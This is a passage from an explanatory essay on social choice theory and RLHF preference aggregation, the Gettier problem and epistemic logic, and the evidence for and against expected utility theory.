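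Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule always picks one winner, at least three candidates can win, and there is no dictator, then some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Single-peaked preferences are again an exception. If the housemates adopt the middle favourite temperature, someone who wants 22 degrees when the middle is 20 gains nothing by asking for 30.

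Voters can also submit grades, such as "good" or "poor", instead of rankings. Ranking the options by their median grade meets all five of Arrow's conditions, once we restate them for grades. Arrow acknowledged this possibility late in life. But the method requires voters to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If we place no limit on how their standards may differ, grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem much like Arrow's applies.

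### Harsanyi's sum

Grades give some indication of how strongly people prefer one thing to another, which Arrow deliberately excluded. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately is not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, and that we also have to compare strengths between people.

John Harsanyi had offered a route to such comparisons in 1955, using lotteries, which give outcomes with stated probabilities. He assumed that each person and the group rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

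1. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities.
2. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of their two utilities, and gives the group the average of its two. The same holds for any other odds.
3. A quantity that depends only on a list of numbers, and averages whenever they do, is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

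Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that this result doesn't prove utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, because its utilities only represent people's choices between lotteries. Suppose Ann and Bob dislike risk, so that each one's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Ann a well-being of 100 and Bob 0, and another gives each of them 49. The first has the higher total well-being, 100 against 98, but with equal weights Harsanyi's sum is higher for the second, 14 against 10.

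The example assumes that well-being has a numerical scale of its own. Greaves (*A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, 2016) denies this and concludes that Harsanyi did as much for utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. Weymark (*Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, 2005) conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory identified in one defence of Harsanyi. Nobody in this debate disputes the mathematics, but the theorem doesn't supply the weights, so anyone who applies it still has to decide how Ann's utility compares with Bob's.

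### Rights and verdicts

Even two people can produce a conflict if they have rights. In Sen's 1970 example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

- Between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude has the right to decide, and chooses nobody.
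- Between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd has the right to decide, and chooses to read it.
- Both prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd.

The group therefore prefers Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, Lewd reading it to nobody reading it, and nobody reading it to Prude reading it. These preferences form a cycle, even though Sen assumed only unanimity, unrestricted preferences and a minimal right for each person. One response is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives, but then the group sometimes overrides what everybody wants.

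Groups also have trouble combining judgements. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it:

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in 1986, and lawyers call this one the doctrinal paradox. The court can find the defendant liable if it votes on the two reasons, but not liable if it votes on the outcome. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved an impossibility theorem for judgements that resembles Arrow's.

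### Eighty-four theorems in a day

Computers can now find many such conflicts. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (Geist and Endriss, 2014) studies how someone should rank sets of prizes when they will receive one prize from the set but can't choose which. It proves that, for a broad class of axioms, a conflict that arises with a few prizes also arises with any larger number. A program can therefore translate each small case into true-or-false variables and check whether any ranking satisfies the axioms.

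The program checked about a million combinations of 20 published axioms, with up to eight prizes, in roughly a day. Nearly a third were inconsistent. These conflicts reduce to 84 minimal theorems, some of them trivial, such as the one stating that a person can't both seek and avoid uncertainty.

Another of the 84 contradicted a published result. Number the prizes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

1. Someone who dislikes uncertainty prefers {2} to {1, 3}. Adding the same prize to both sets should not reverse a preference, so {2, 4} is at least as good as {1, 3, 4}.
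2. Adding a better prize to a single prize improves the set, so {3, 4} is better than {4}. Adding prize 1 to both, {1, 3, 4} is at least as good as {1, 4}.
3. Replacing the better prize in a pair with a still better one improves the pair, so {1, 4} is better than {2, 4}.
4. By steps 2 and 3, {1, 3, 4} is better than {2, 4}, which contradicts step 1.

In 2000 three economists had published a proof that one particular ranking, and no other, satisfies these four principles. Ricardo Arlegi pointed out in 2003 that this ranking violates one of them, but he did not show that every ranking violates at least one.

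Arrow's corrected theorem has held, and Geist and Endriss note that researchers have verified it with proof-checking software. It shows that the idea it formalised, a group will that we can always read off from individual rankings, has limits. The theorem rules out a method that works for all possible preferences and uses only rankings, but many groups have preferences without cycles, and many know something about how strongly their members feel. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that government by the will of the people is incoherent, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

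### Training AI on human ratings

Developers of chatbots also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers x to y is

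1 / (1 + e^−(score of x − score of y)).

The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and 90% for x when x scores 2.2 higher. It treats disagreement as noise around a single shared opinion. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that developers should instead use social choice theory to decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it.

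Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often raters prefer each answer to a random alternative. This holds if there is enough data and each answer has a separate score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026; Daniel Halpern, not Joseph), traces the mathematics back to Ernst Zermelo and gives a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so an answer with a higher actual win rate has a higher score.

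Suppose three raters rank three answers ABC and two rank them BCA:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B gets the highest score. C comes directly below B in both rankings, so it could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Without C, A would have won 60% to 40%. This matters because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody has to define how similar answers must be to count as near-copies.

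The Borda count does at least respect unanimity. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that reward models can lose even this property once they have to generalise. They studied models that compute an answer's score as a weighted sum of its features. A small invented case shows how the failure can arise. Suppose the features are accuracy and warmth, all raters value accuracy, nine in ten like warmth, and one in ten strongly dislikes it. The raters judge three pairs equally often:

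| How the first answer differs from the second | Raters who prefer the first |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 more accurate | 100% |
| 1 warmer, 1 less accurate | 90% |
| 2 warmer, 2 more accurate | 90% |

The last two pairs have the same split, so the formula must give them roughly the same score gap. It can do this only if accuracy has a negative weight. The best-fitting weights are about 1.6 for warmth and −0.4 for accuracy, so the model scores the less accurate answer higher in the first pair, even though every rater preferred the more accurate one.

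Real reward models are more flexible than this, though Halpern and colleagues report that the failure extends to richer models. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) recounts how Ge and colleagues avoided the failure by adapting a voting rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preference less often than the standard method. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du design training objectives that correspond to different voting rules, so developers can choose a rule deliberately.

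A different problem is that comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the resulting loss. They gave each user utilities between 0 and 1 and let β stand for how sharply choices respond to them. With β = 10, a user picks an answer that is better by 0.1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 0.3 about 95% of the time. Consider two populations:

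- 60% prefer x to y by 0.3, and 40% prefer y to x by 1.
- Everyone prefers x to y by about 0.03.

In both populations, x wins about 57% of comparisons. But y is better on average in the first and x in the second, so no method that uses only one comparison per person can choose the better option in both.

An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. For β = 10, users may get only about a fifth of the achievable utility. RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large. Developers limit how far training may move a chatbot from its earlier behaviour, and under this limit RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

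Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority comparison, instead of scoring each answer. For Condorcet's cycle, this means giving each answer a third of the time. The method's distortion is about β/2 with or without the limit. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the study of distortion to groups of users.

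These are worst cases, and they depend on developers asking each person for too few comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. A developer could then optimise for average utility or for an objective that gives more weight to the worst-off.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject aggregated preferences as a goal because such preferences may not match people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. They argue that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their roles and that everyone affected has negotiated. This addresses the worry that a majority might want something bad, but the people who negotiate the standards will disagree too. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that somebody still has to combine different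 people's views about what belongs in a "constitution", the written principles on which some developers train their models.

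## Why has knowledge resisted definition while its logic is in use?

Arrow could prove theorems about collective choice because he first stated exact conditions. Philosophers trying to define knowledge, like those trying to define actual causation, mainly tested their definitions against examples, and they found counterexamples to one definition after another. Over the same decades, logicians wrote down axioms for knowledge that computer scientists now use to design networks.

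### Justified true belief

The usual starting point is that someone knows something if and only if:

- it is true,
- they believe it, and
- they are justified in believing it.

The third condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who feels certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, took versions of this definition from Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer and refuted them in three pages. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that whoever is justified in believing A is also justified in believing what they deduce from A. One of his two cases runs as follows:

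1. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket.
2. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
3. In fact Smith will get the job. Smith also happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, but doesn't know it.

Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. But it is true because of coins he has never counted, so he does not know it.

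Such cases date back at least to the eighth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) quotes one from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which thirsty travellers walk towards a mirage and find real water there, under a rock. The entry also calls it a convenient fiction that philosophers had widely accepted the definition before Gettier. The definition was overturned, but it had not prevailed for as long as textbooks suggest.

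### The repairs

Requiring that a known belief not rest on a false premise rules out Smith's case, because he reasoned from the falsehood that Jones would get the job. But people can be lucky in the same way without reasoning from any premise. Suppose James looks at a field and sees a robot that looks exactly like a dog, while a real dog is hidden a few feet away. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true and justified, but he formed it just by looking, without inferring it from anything.

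Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that the fact must cause the belief. This handles James's case, because the hidden dog did not cause his belief. In 1976, however, Goldman published a case that Carl Ginet had thought of. Henry is driving through a county full of barn façades that look like real barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes it is a barn. The barn causes his belief, but most philosophers deny that Henry knows it is a barn, since any façade would have fooled him.

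The same case threatens reliabilism, which replaces justification with the requirement that a belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Henry's eyesight is such a process. A reliabilist can answer that looking at barns is unreliable in this county, but then needs a rule for how narrowly to describe the process, because "looking at this particular barn" is perfectly reliable.

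Robert Nozick suggested in 1981 that knowledge tracks the truth, meaning that the person would not hold the belief if it were false, and would still hold it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. Henry fails the first test, because if there had been no barn, he might well have been looking at a façade and still believed it was a barn. Saul Kripke changed the case so that façades are always green and real barns always red. If there had been no red barn, Henry would not have believed that he was seeing one. On Nozick's theory, Henry therefore knows that there is a red barn in front of him but doesn't know that there is a barn.

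Nozick accepted that someone can know one thing without knowing what plainly follows from it. He held, for example, that we know we have hands but don't know that no demon is deceiving us about them. Most philosophers were unwilling to accept this. Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* adds thirteen more counterexamples to Nozick's theory.

In 1999 Ernest Sosa proposed a different condition, called safety, which requires the belief to be true in all nearby situations where the person holds it. Under this condition we can know that there is no demon, as long as no nearby situation contains one. But philosophers disagree about what counts as nearby. In an example by Juan Comesaña, Judy gives every guest correct directions to a party, but the host will move the party if Judy sees Michael. One guest almost came disguised as Michael. He seems to know where the party is, even though his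 belief could easily have been false.

Linda Zagzebski explained in 1994 why so many repairs had failed. Take any extra condition that a justified but false belief could also meet, and proceed in two steps:

1. Describe such a belief. For example, Mary sees her husband's brother in the living room, mistakes him for her husband, and concludes that her husband is in the room.
2. Make the belief true by luck. Her husband is also in the room, but out of her sight.

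Mary now meets every condition and still lacks knowledge. The recipe works against any condition that does not guarantee truth. Requiring that the belief not be true by luck does guarantee truth, but then the wrong sort of luck has to be defined, since someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle was lucky and still knows what they learn from it. In Sosa's later theory, knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's skill, just as an archer's shot may hit because of the archer's. This excludes Smith but seems to include Henry, whose eyesight worked perfectly, and Sosa accepted that Henry knows.

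### Giving up the definition

Timothy Williamson proposed in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that philosophers stop trying to define knowledge in simpler terms. Few concepts have such definitions, and decades of failed attempts suggested that knowledge has none. Williamson instead used knowledge to explain other things. For example, he held that a person's evidence is exactly what they know.

*Williamson on Defining Knowledge* (2020) describes the target of this argument more narrowly. It says that past failures are evidence against definitions that list separate conditions, and that Williamson himself offered a definition of another kind. The evidence is also weaker than the number of failures suggests, since many of the failed definitions were small variations on one another.

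Philosophers did learn from the search for a definition. Williamson agrees that knowledge requires truth, belief, justification and a form of safety, though he thinks we sometimes have to judge whether someone knows before we can tell whether their belief is safe. Edward Craig drew a different lesson in 1990. He asked what people need the concept of knowledge for, answered that they use it to identify reliable informants, and built his account around that purpose, even though the account conflicts with some judgements about whether someone knows.

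### Who shares Gettier's judgement?

All these refutations assume that philosophers' judgements about the cases are correct. *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (Weinberg, Nichols and Stich, 2001) tested whether other people share those judgements. Students read about Bob, who thinks that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Bob doesn't know that thieves took the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, another American car. Of 66 Western students, 74% answered that Bob "only believes" that Jill drives an American car, compared with 43% of 23 East Asian students and 39% of 23 students with Indian backgrounds.

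The difference did not appear in larger samples. In *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, Kim and Yuan gave the same story to students at Yale, and 85% of 82 East Asian participants and 86% of 58 white participants denied that Bob knows. Separate studies by Jennifer Nagel and Hamid Seyedsayamdost also failed to find the original difference.

Those participants lived in English-speaking countries. For *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues therefore questioned people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages, and analysed answers from 245 of them. Participants chose whether the person in the story "knows" or feels as if he knows but actually doesn't. Between 65% and 95% answered that he doesn't know, depending on the country and the story.

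A larger study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017), analysed answers from 2,230 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages. In its story, a hospital tells Paul that it has admitted a Mary Jones, which is his wife's name, so he concludes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is a different woman, but his wife happens to be in another hospital. At 23 sites, roughly 70% to 90% of participants said that Paul only thought he knew his wife was in hospital. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel.

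Participants had also answered a plain yes-or-no question about whether Paul knew. On this question, a clear majority denied knowledge at no more than eight sites, and most people in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said that he knew. The researchers included the longer question because "know" can also mean "feel certain", but it may push people towards the philosophers' answer. In the four-country study, however, people who answered the same kind of question about an ordinary case usually said "knows", so the wording alone can't explain why people deny knowledge.

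Judgements about cases with fakes, like Henry's barns, are less secure. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, gave 4,724 people in 19 regions three stories of this kind. Participants said that the person knew in 43% of cases, compared with 57% when the story had no fakes and 18% when the belief was false. In one story, Darrel correctly identifies the only squirrel of its species among many near-identical animals of another species, and 60% said that he knew. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey also found that judgements depend on the type of case, and that this pattern differs somewhat between India and the United States. Gettier's own objection therefore looks solid, but the barn case was a weaker reason to reject causal or reliability theories of knowledge than philosophers assumed.

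### Hintikka's possible worlds

In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka asked how statements about knowledge follow from one another. He defined an agent as knowing A if A is true in every possible world that the agent's information leaves open. Suppose a coin lies heads up under a cup. Ann has looked at it, and Ben knows this but hasn't looked himself. Ann's information leaves open only worlds where the coin shows heads, so she knows that it does. Ben's information leaves open worlds with heads and worlds with tails, so he doesn't know which side is up. But Ann has looked in all of these worlds, so Ben knows that she knows.

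Let KA mean that the agent knows A. If the agent's information sorts worlds into groups that the agent can't tell apart, the logic called S5 holds:

- Distribution: if K(if A then B) and KA, then KB.
- Truth: if KA, then A.
- Positive introspection: if KA, then K(KA).
- Negative introspection: if not KA, then K(not KA).
- Rule: if the logic proves A, it also proves KA.

Hintikka himself rejected negative introspection, the principle that an agent who does not know something knows that they do not know it. Smith's case shows why. Smith did not know that Jones would get the job, since it was false, but he thought he knew, so he did not know that he didn't. The modeller applies the truth axiom, that whatever an agent knows is true, from outside the agent. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove, for every statement, that if the statement is provable in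 the system, it is true.

A bigger problem is logical omniscience:

1. Suppose B follows logically from A. Then the logic proves "if A then B".
2. By the rule, the agent knows that if A then B.
3. By distribution, if the agent knows A, the agent knows B.

Someone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would therefore know all their consequences, including theorems that nobody has proved.

Hintikka's first response was to reinterpret the logic. It describes what people are committed to, since we can show someone who knows A that B follows. Later repairs change the definition:

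- Impossible worlds: the agent's information may leave open worlds where A and "if A then B" are true but B is false.
- Awareness: the agent explicitly knows A only if A is also on a list of sentences that the agent is aware of.
- Algorithmic knowledge: the agent knows A if its own procedure for answering questions confirms A.

Models that use impossible worlds or awareness lists can match almost any pattern of ignorance, but they predict little because the modeller has to choose the worlds or lists. Models of algorithmic knowledge make definite predictions, but only for an agent whose procedure we can state.

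### Three muddy children

The logic is most useful for reasoning about what several agents know about each other. In one puzzle, Ann, Ben and Cal all have muddy foreheads. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. They answer truthfully and at the same time, and everyone knows that they reason perfectly.

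| What has happened | Combinations left | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 8 | Each child may be muddy or clean |
| The father speaks | 7 | They can't all be clean |
| All answer "no" | 4 | A lone muddy child would have seen two clean foreheads and said "yes" |
| All answer "no" again | 1 | With two muddy children, each would have seen only one other and now said "yes" |

Only the combination with three muddy children is left, so when the father asks a third time, all three say "yes".

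The puzzle is that the father told them something they could already see, yet they would have gone on answering "no" forever if he had said nothing. Before he spoke, Ann thought that she might be clean. If she were, Ben would see mud only on Cal and think that he might be clean too. If Ben were also clean, Cal would see no mud at all. So Ann did not know that Ben knew that Cal knew that someone was muddy.

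*Common knowledge revisited* explains that the father adds common knowledge, which means that everyone knows that someone is muddy, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Common knowledge is sometimes impossible to get. Two generals, A and B, camp on opposite hills with the enemy between them. They will win if they attack together, but neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They have no plan yet, and the enemy may capture any messenger. If A sends "attack at dawn", A doesn't know that the message arrived. If B confirms, B doesn't know that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

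No number of confirmations is enough:

1. Suppose some procedure makes both generals attack after n messages get through.
2. The sender of the last of these can't tell whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it hadn't.
3. If the procedure is correct, the other general would then attack too. So they also attack after n − 1 messages.
4. Repeating the argument, they attack after no messages at all, although they had no plan to.

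Computer scientists already knew that the task was impossible. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, explained why in terms of knowledge. They proved that whenever the generals attack under a correct procedure, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also proved that when messages may fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* gives the related theorem that if there is no limit on how long delivery may take, it can never be common knowledge that a message has arrived.

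The theorem rules out only a guarantee of coordination. People still arrange meetings by email because they accept a small risk of failure. If each messenger has a 90% chance of getting through, a general who sends ten and then attacks has only a one in ten billion chance of attacking alone.

Designers of distributed systems, in which separate computers cooperate by exchanging messages, use such results to decide what to aim for. No procedure can guarantee that two banks' computers, connected by an unreliable network, record a transfer at the same moment. Standard procedures instead guarantee that the two records never conflict, though one computer may have to wait for the other.

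The logic also helps designers find procedures. In 1992 Halpern and Lenore Zuck started from instructions such as "keep sending this item until you know that the receiver has it", derived several procedures for sending data over faulty lines, and proved that they work. Cynthia Dwork and Moses studied networks where computers may crash but messages between working ones arrive on time. Common knowledge is possible in these networks, and Dwork and Moses used it to design a procedure that reaches simultaneous agreement as early as any procedure could.

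### Which worlds count?

Hintikka's definition gives the right answer about Smith, that he doesn't know, if his evidence leaves open a world where he gets the job with nine coins in his pocket. But in that world the company president is wrong about who will get the job, and if we count every world where an informant is wrong, hardly anyone can learn anything from what others say. Several philosophers, including Goldman, have proposed that knowing means ruling out the relevant alternatives, but they have not agreed on which ones are relevant. Henry's barn façades are a standard example of the difficulty.

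Halpern and Moses could avoid that dispute. They define a computer as knowing A if A is true at every point, in every possible run of the system, where that computer's internal state is the same as it is now. The procedure and the assumptions about the network determine the possible runs, so the engineer can work out which worlds count. The definition only has to give correct results about what computers can do with the information they have, whether or not it matches what people say about computers.

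Philosophers who wanted to analyse the ordinary concept could not narrow it this way, because every clear judgement about a case counted as evidence. They used such judgements to reject justified true belief and most of its early repairs, and are now split among theories based on safety, theories based on skill, and Williamson's approach. The core of Hintikka's epistemic logic has lasted since 1962, but the logic does not describe agents whose reasoning is limited.

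S5's assumption that agents know everything that follows logically from what they know also causes problems in engineering. The security of many codes depends on a public number whose factors are secret. Those factors follow logically from the number, so an eavesdropper modelled in S5 who sees the number already knows them and can read every message. To analyse such codes, researchers have to model what an eavesdropper can compute in the time available.

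## Is expected utility the right theory of rational choice?

Expected utility theory, like epistemic logic, describes an idealised agent. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by expected utility, the average of an option's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a walk has a utility of 10 for Ann if it stays dry and −5 if it rains, while staying in has a utility of 4. If the chance of rain is 30%, the walk has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, which is more than 4, so she should go.

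Economists have used expected utility theory both to predict what people choose and to define what they ought to choose. It has done worse as a way to predict choices than as a standard for them.

### The axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory from axioms about preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four:

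- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a 50% chance of L to a 50% chance of M when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

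They proved that an agent who satisfies all four ranks lotteries by expected utility:

1. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0.
2. By continuity, for any other outcome there is a lottery between the best and the worst that the agent likes exactly as much. Let the outcome's utility be the chance of the best in that lottery.
3. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching simple one, and the agent will like the result just as much.
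4. Only the best and worst outcomes are now left. The total chance of the best is each original outcome's probability times its utility, added up, which is the lottery's expected utility.
5. The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it prefers a higher expected utility.

The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem doesn't show that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms, or that one who satisfies them calculates anything. It also doesn't limit what the agent may want. The utilities summarise preferences, and Sen and Weymark questioned, in relation to Harsanyi's sum, whether they also measure well-being.

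Lotteries come with known probabilities, but a cook deciding whether to add another egg to an omelette isn't told the probability that it is rotten. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage therefore replaced lotteries with acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. Adding the egg gives a bigger omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. Someone who would rather win $100 if the egg is fresh than $100 if it is rotten treats "fresh" as more likely, and enough comparisons of this kind determine the probability they assign to it. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences between acts obey his axioms chooses as if they had one definite set of probabilities and were maximising expected utility. His counterpart to the independence axiom is the sure-thing principle, that our preference between two acts should not depend on what happens in states where both have the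 same outcome.

### Two patterns that break the axioms

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, u and v, respectively.

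1. Preferring A to B requires u > 0.89u + 0.1v, so 0.11u > 0.1v.
2. Preferring D to C requires 0.1v > 0.11u.

No values of u and v satisfy both. The table shows how the common pattern violates independence. Tickets 12–100 pay the same within each pair, so they shouldn't affect either choice, and without them the two pairs are identical. Savage himself chose the common pattern when Allais gave him such a problem. He later laid out the options by ticket, decided he had made a mistake, and changed one of his answers.

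Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example challenges the probabilities in Savage's theory. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are someone's probabilities for the three colours, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r.

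People seem to avoid bets with unknown odds. One rule that fits this behaviour is to judge each bet by its worst case across all the mixtures the urn might contain. The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 on red, 0 on black, 1/3 on "red or yellow" and 2/3 on "black or yellow", so the rule favours red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", which are the common choices.

### What people actually choose

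In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported answers to 20 questions about money and risk and proposed prospect theory to explain them. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and a loss counts for more than an equal gain. People also replace probabilities with weights that exaggerate small chances and give extra weight to certainty. Going from a 99% chance of winning something to 100% therefore matters more than going from 10% to 11%, which explains Allais's pattern.

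In 2020 researchers put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The pooled answers matched the original result on 16 of them. When the researchers tested each question separately in each country, 81% of the tests gave a statistically significant result in the original direction, though about three quarters of the effects were smaller than in 1979. This is an excellent replication record for psychology, but Kahneman and Tversky had picked their questions to expose failures of expected utility, so the results don't show how well either theory predicts choices in general.

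In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tested theories of how people choose between gambles, using 9,831 pairs. They trained neural networks to learn the best utility formula each theory allows, instead of guessing one. They then checked how often each theory, with its learned formula, predicted the more popular gamble in new pairs.

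| Theory | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| A mixture that switches between simple theories | 84.2% |
| A network with no theoretical constraints | 84.8% |

Prospect theory beat expected utility by only one point. The biggest improvement came from dropping an assumption both theories make, that the value of a gamble doesn't depend on the other gamble. A reanalysis published in 2024 found that neural networks trained on these online answers did much worse at predicting choices in laboratory experiments, apparently in part because the online participants answered more randomly. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) found that the best predictor was a hybrid that feeds a psychological theory into a learning algorithm. It beat neural networks and dozens of existing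 behavioural models.

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called Allais's pattern "a fragile empirical finding". The pattern is most likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and some versions of the problem tend to produce the reverse.

A related pattern, the common ratio effect, led to a dispute about noise. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 80% of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so by independence, anyone who prefers the 3,000 option in the first pair should also prefer it in the second.

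But people make random errors, and dividing the probabilities also shrinks the difference in expected utility, so errors pull the answers to the second question closer to an even split. A fall from 80% to 55% could happen without anyone's real preference changing. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues instead asked 900 people what amounts they would find as good as various lotteries, and found no systematic effect (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, 2024).

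Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, replied that such valuations have biases of their own. They proposed counting the effect only when the majority switches sides, as it did in 1979. By that test, 41% of 143 earlier studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan's own data, the figure is 10% for each, which suggests that earlier researchers had mostly used amounts and probabilities that produce the effect. This dispute does little to support the rivals of expected utility, since McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, found patterns that none of the leading rivals can explain.

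It also matters whether these choices are mistakes. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, offered people riskless "mirrors" of lotteries, such as 10% of $25 for certain in place of a 10% chance of $25. People misjudged the mirrors much as they are thought to misjudge risk, so the cause may be difficult arithmetic. Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, traced the result to the 75% of participants who had got comprehension questions wrong. The rest mostly valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that the finding still holds for those who had answered correctly if one compares averages instead of medians.

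Expected utility is therefore wrong as an exact description of how people choose, though it remains a decent approximation and no replacement has clearly succeeded. But people also make mistakes in arithmetic, which is no reason to revise arithmetic, and their departures from expected utility may likewise be mistakes. To criticise expected utility as a standard for rational choice, one has to show that a person can violate its axioms without being irrational.

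### Money pumps

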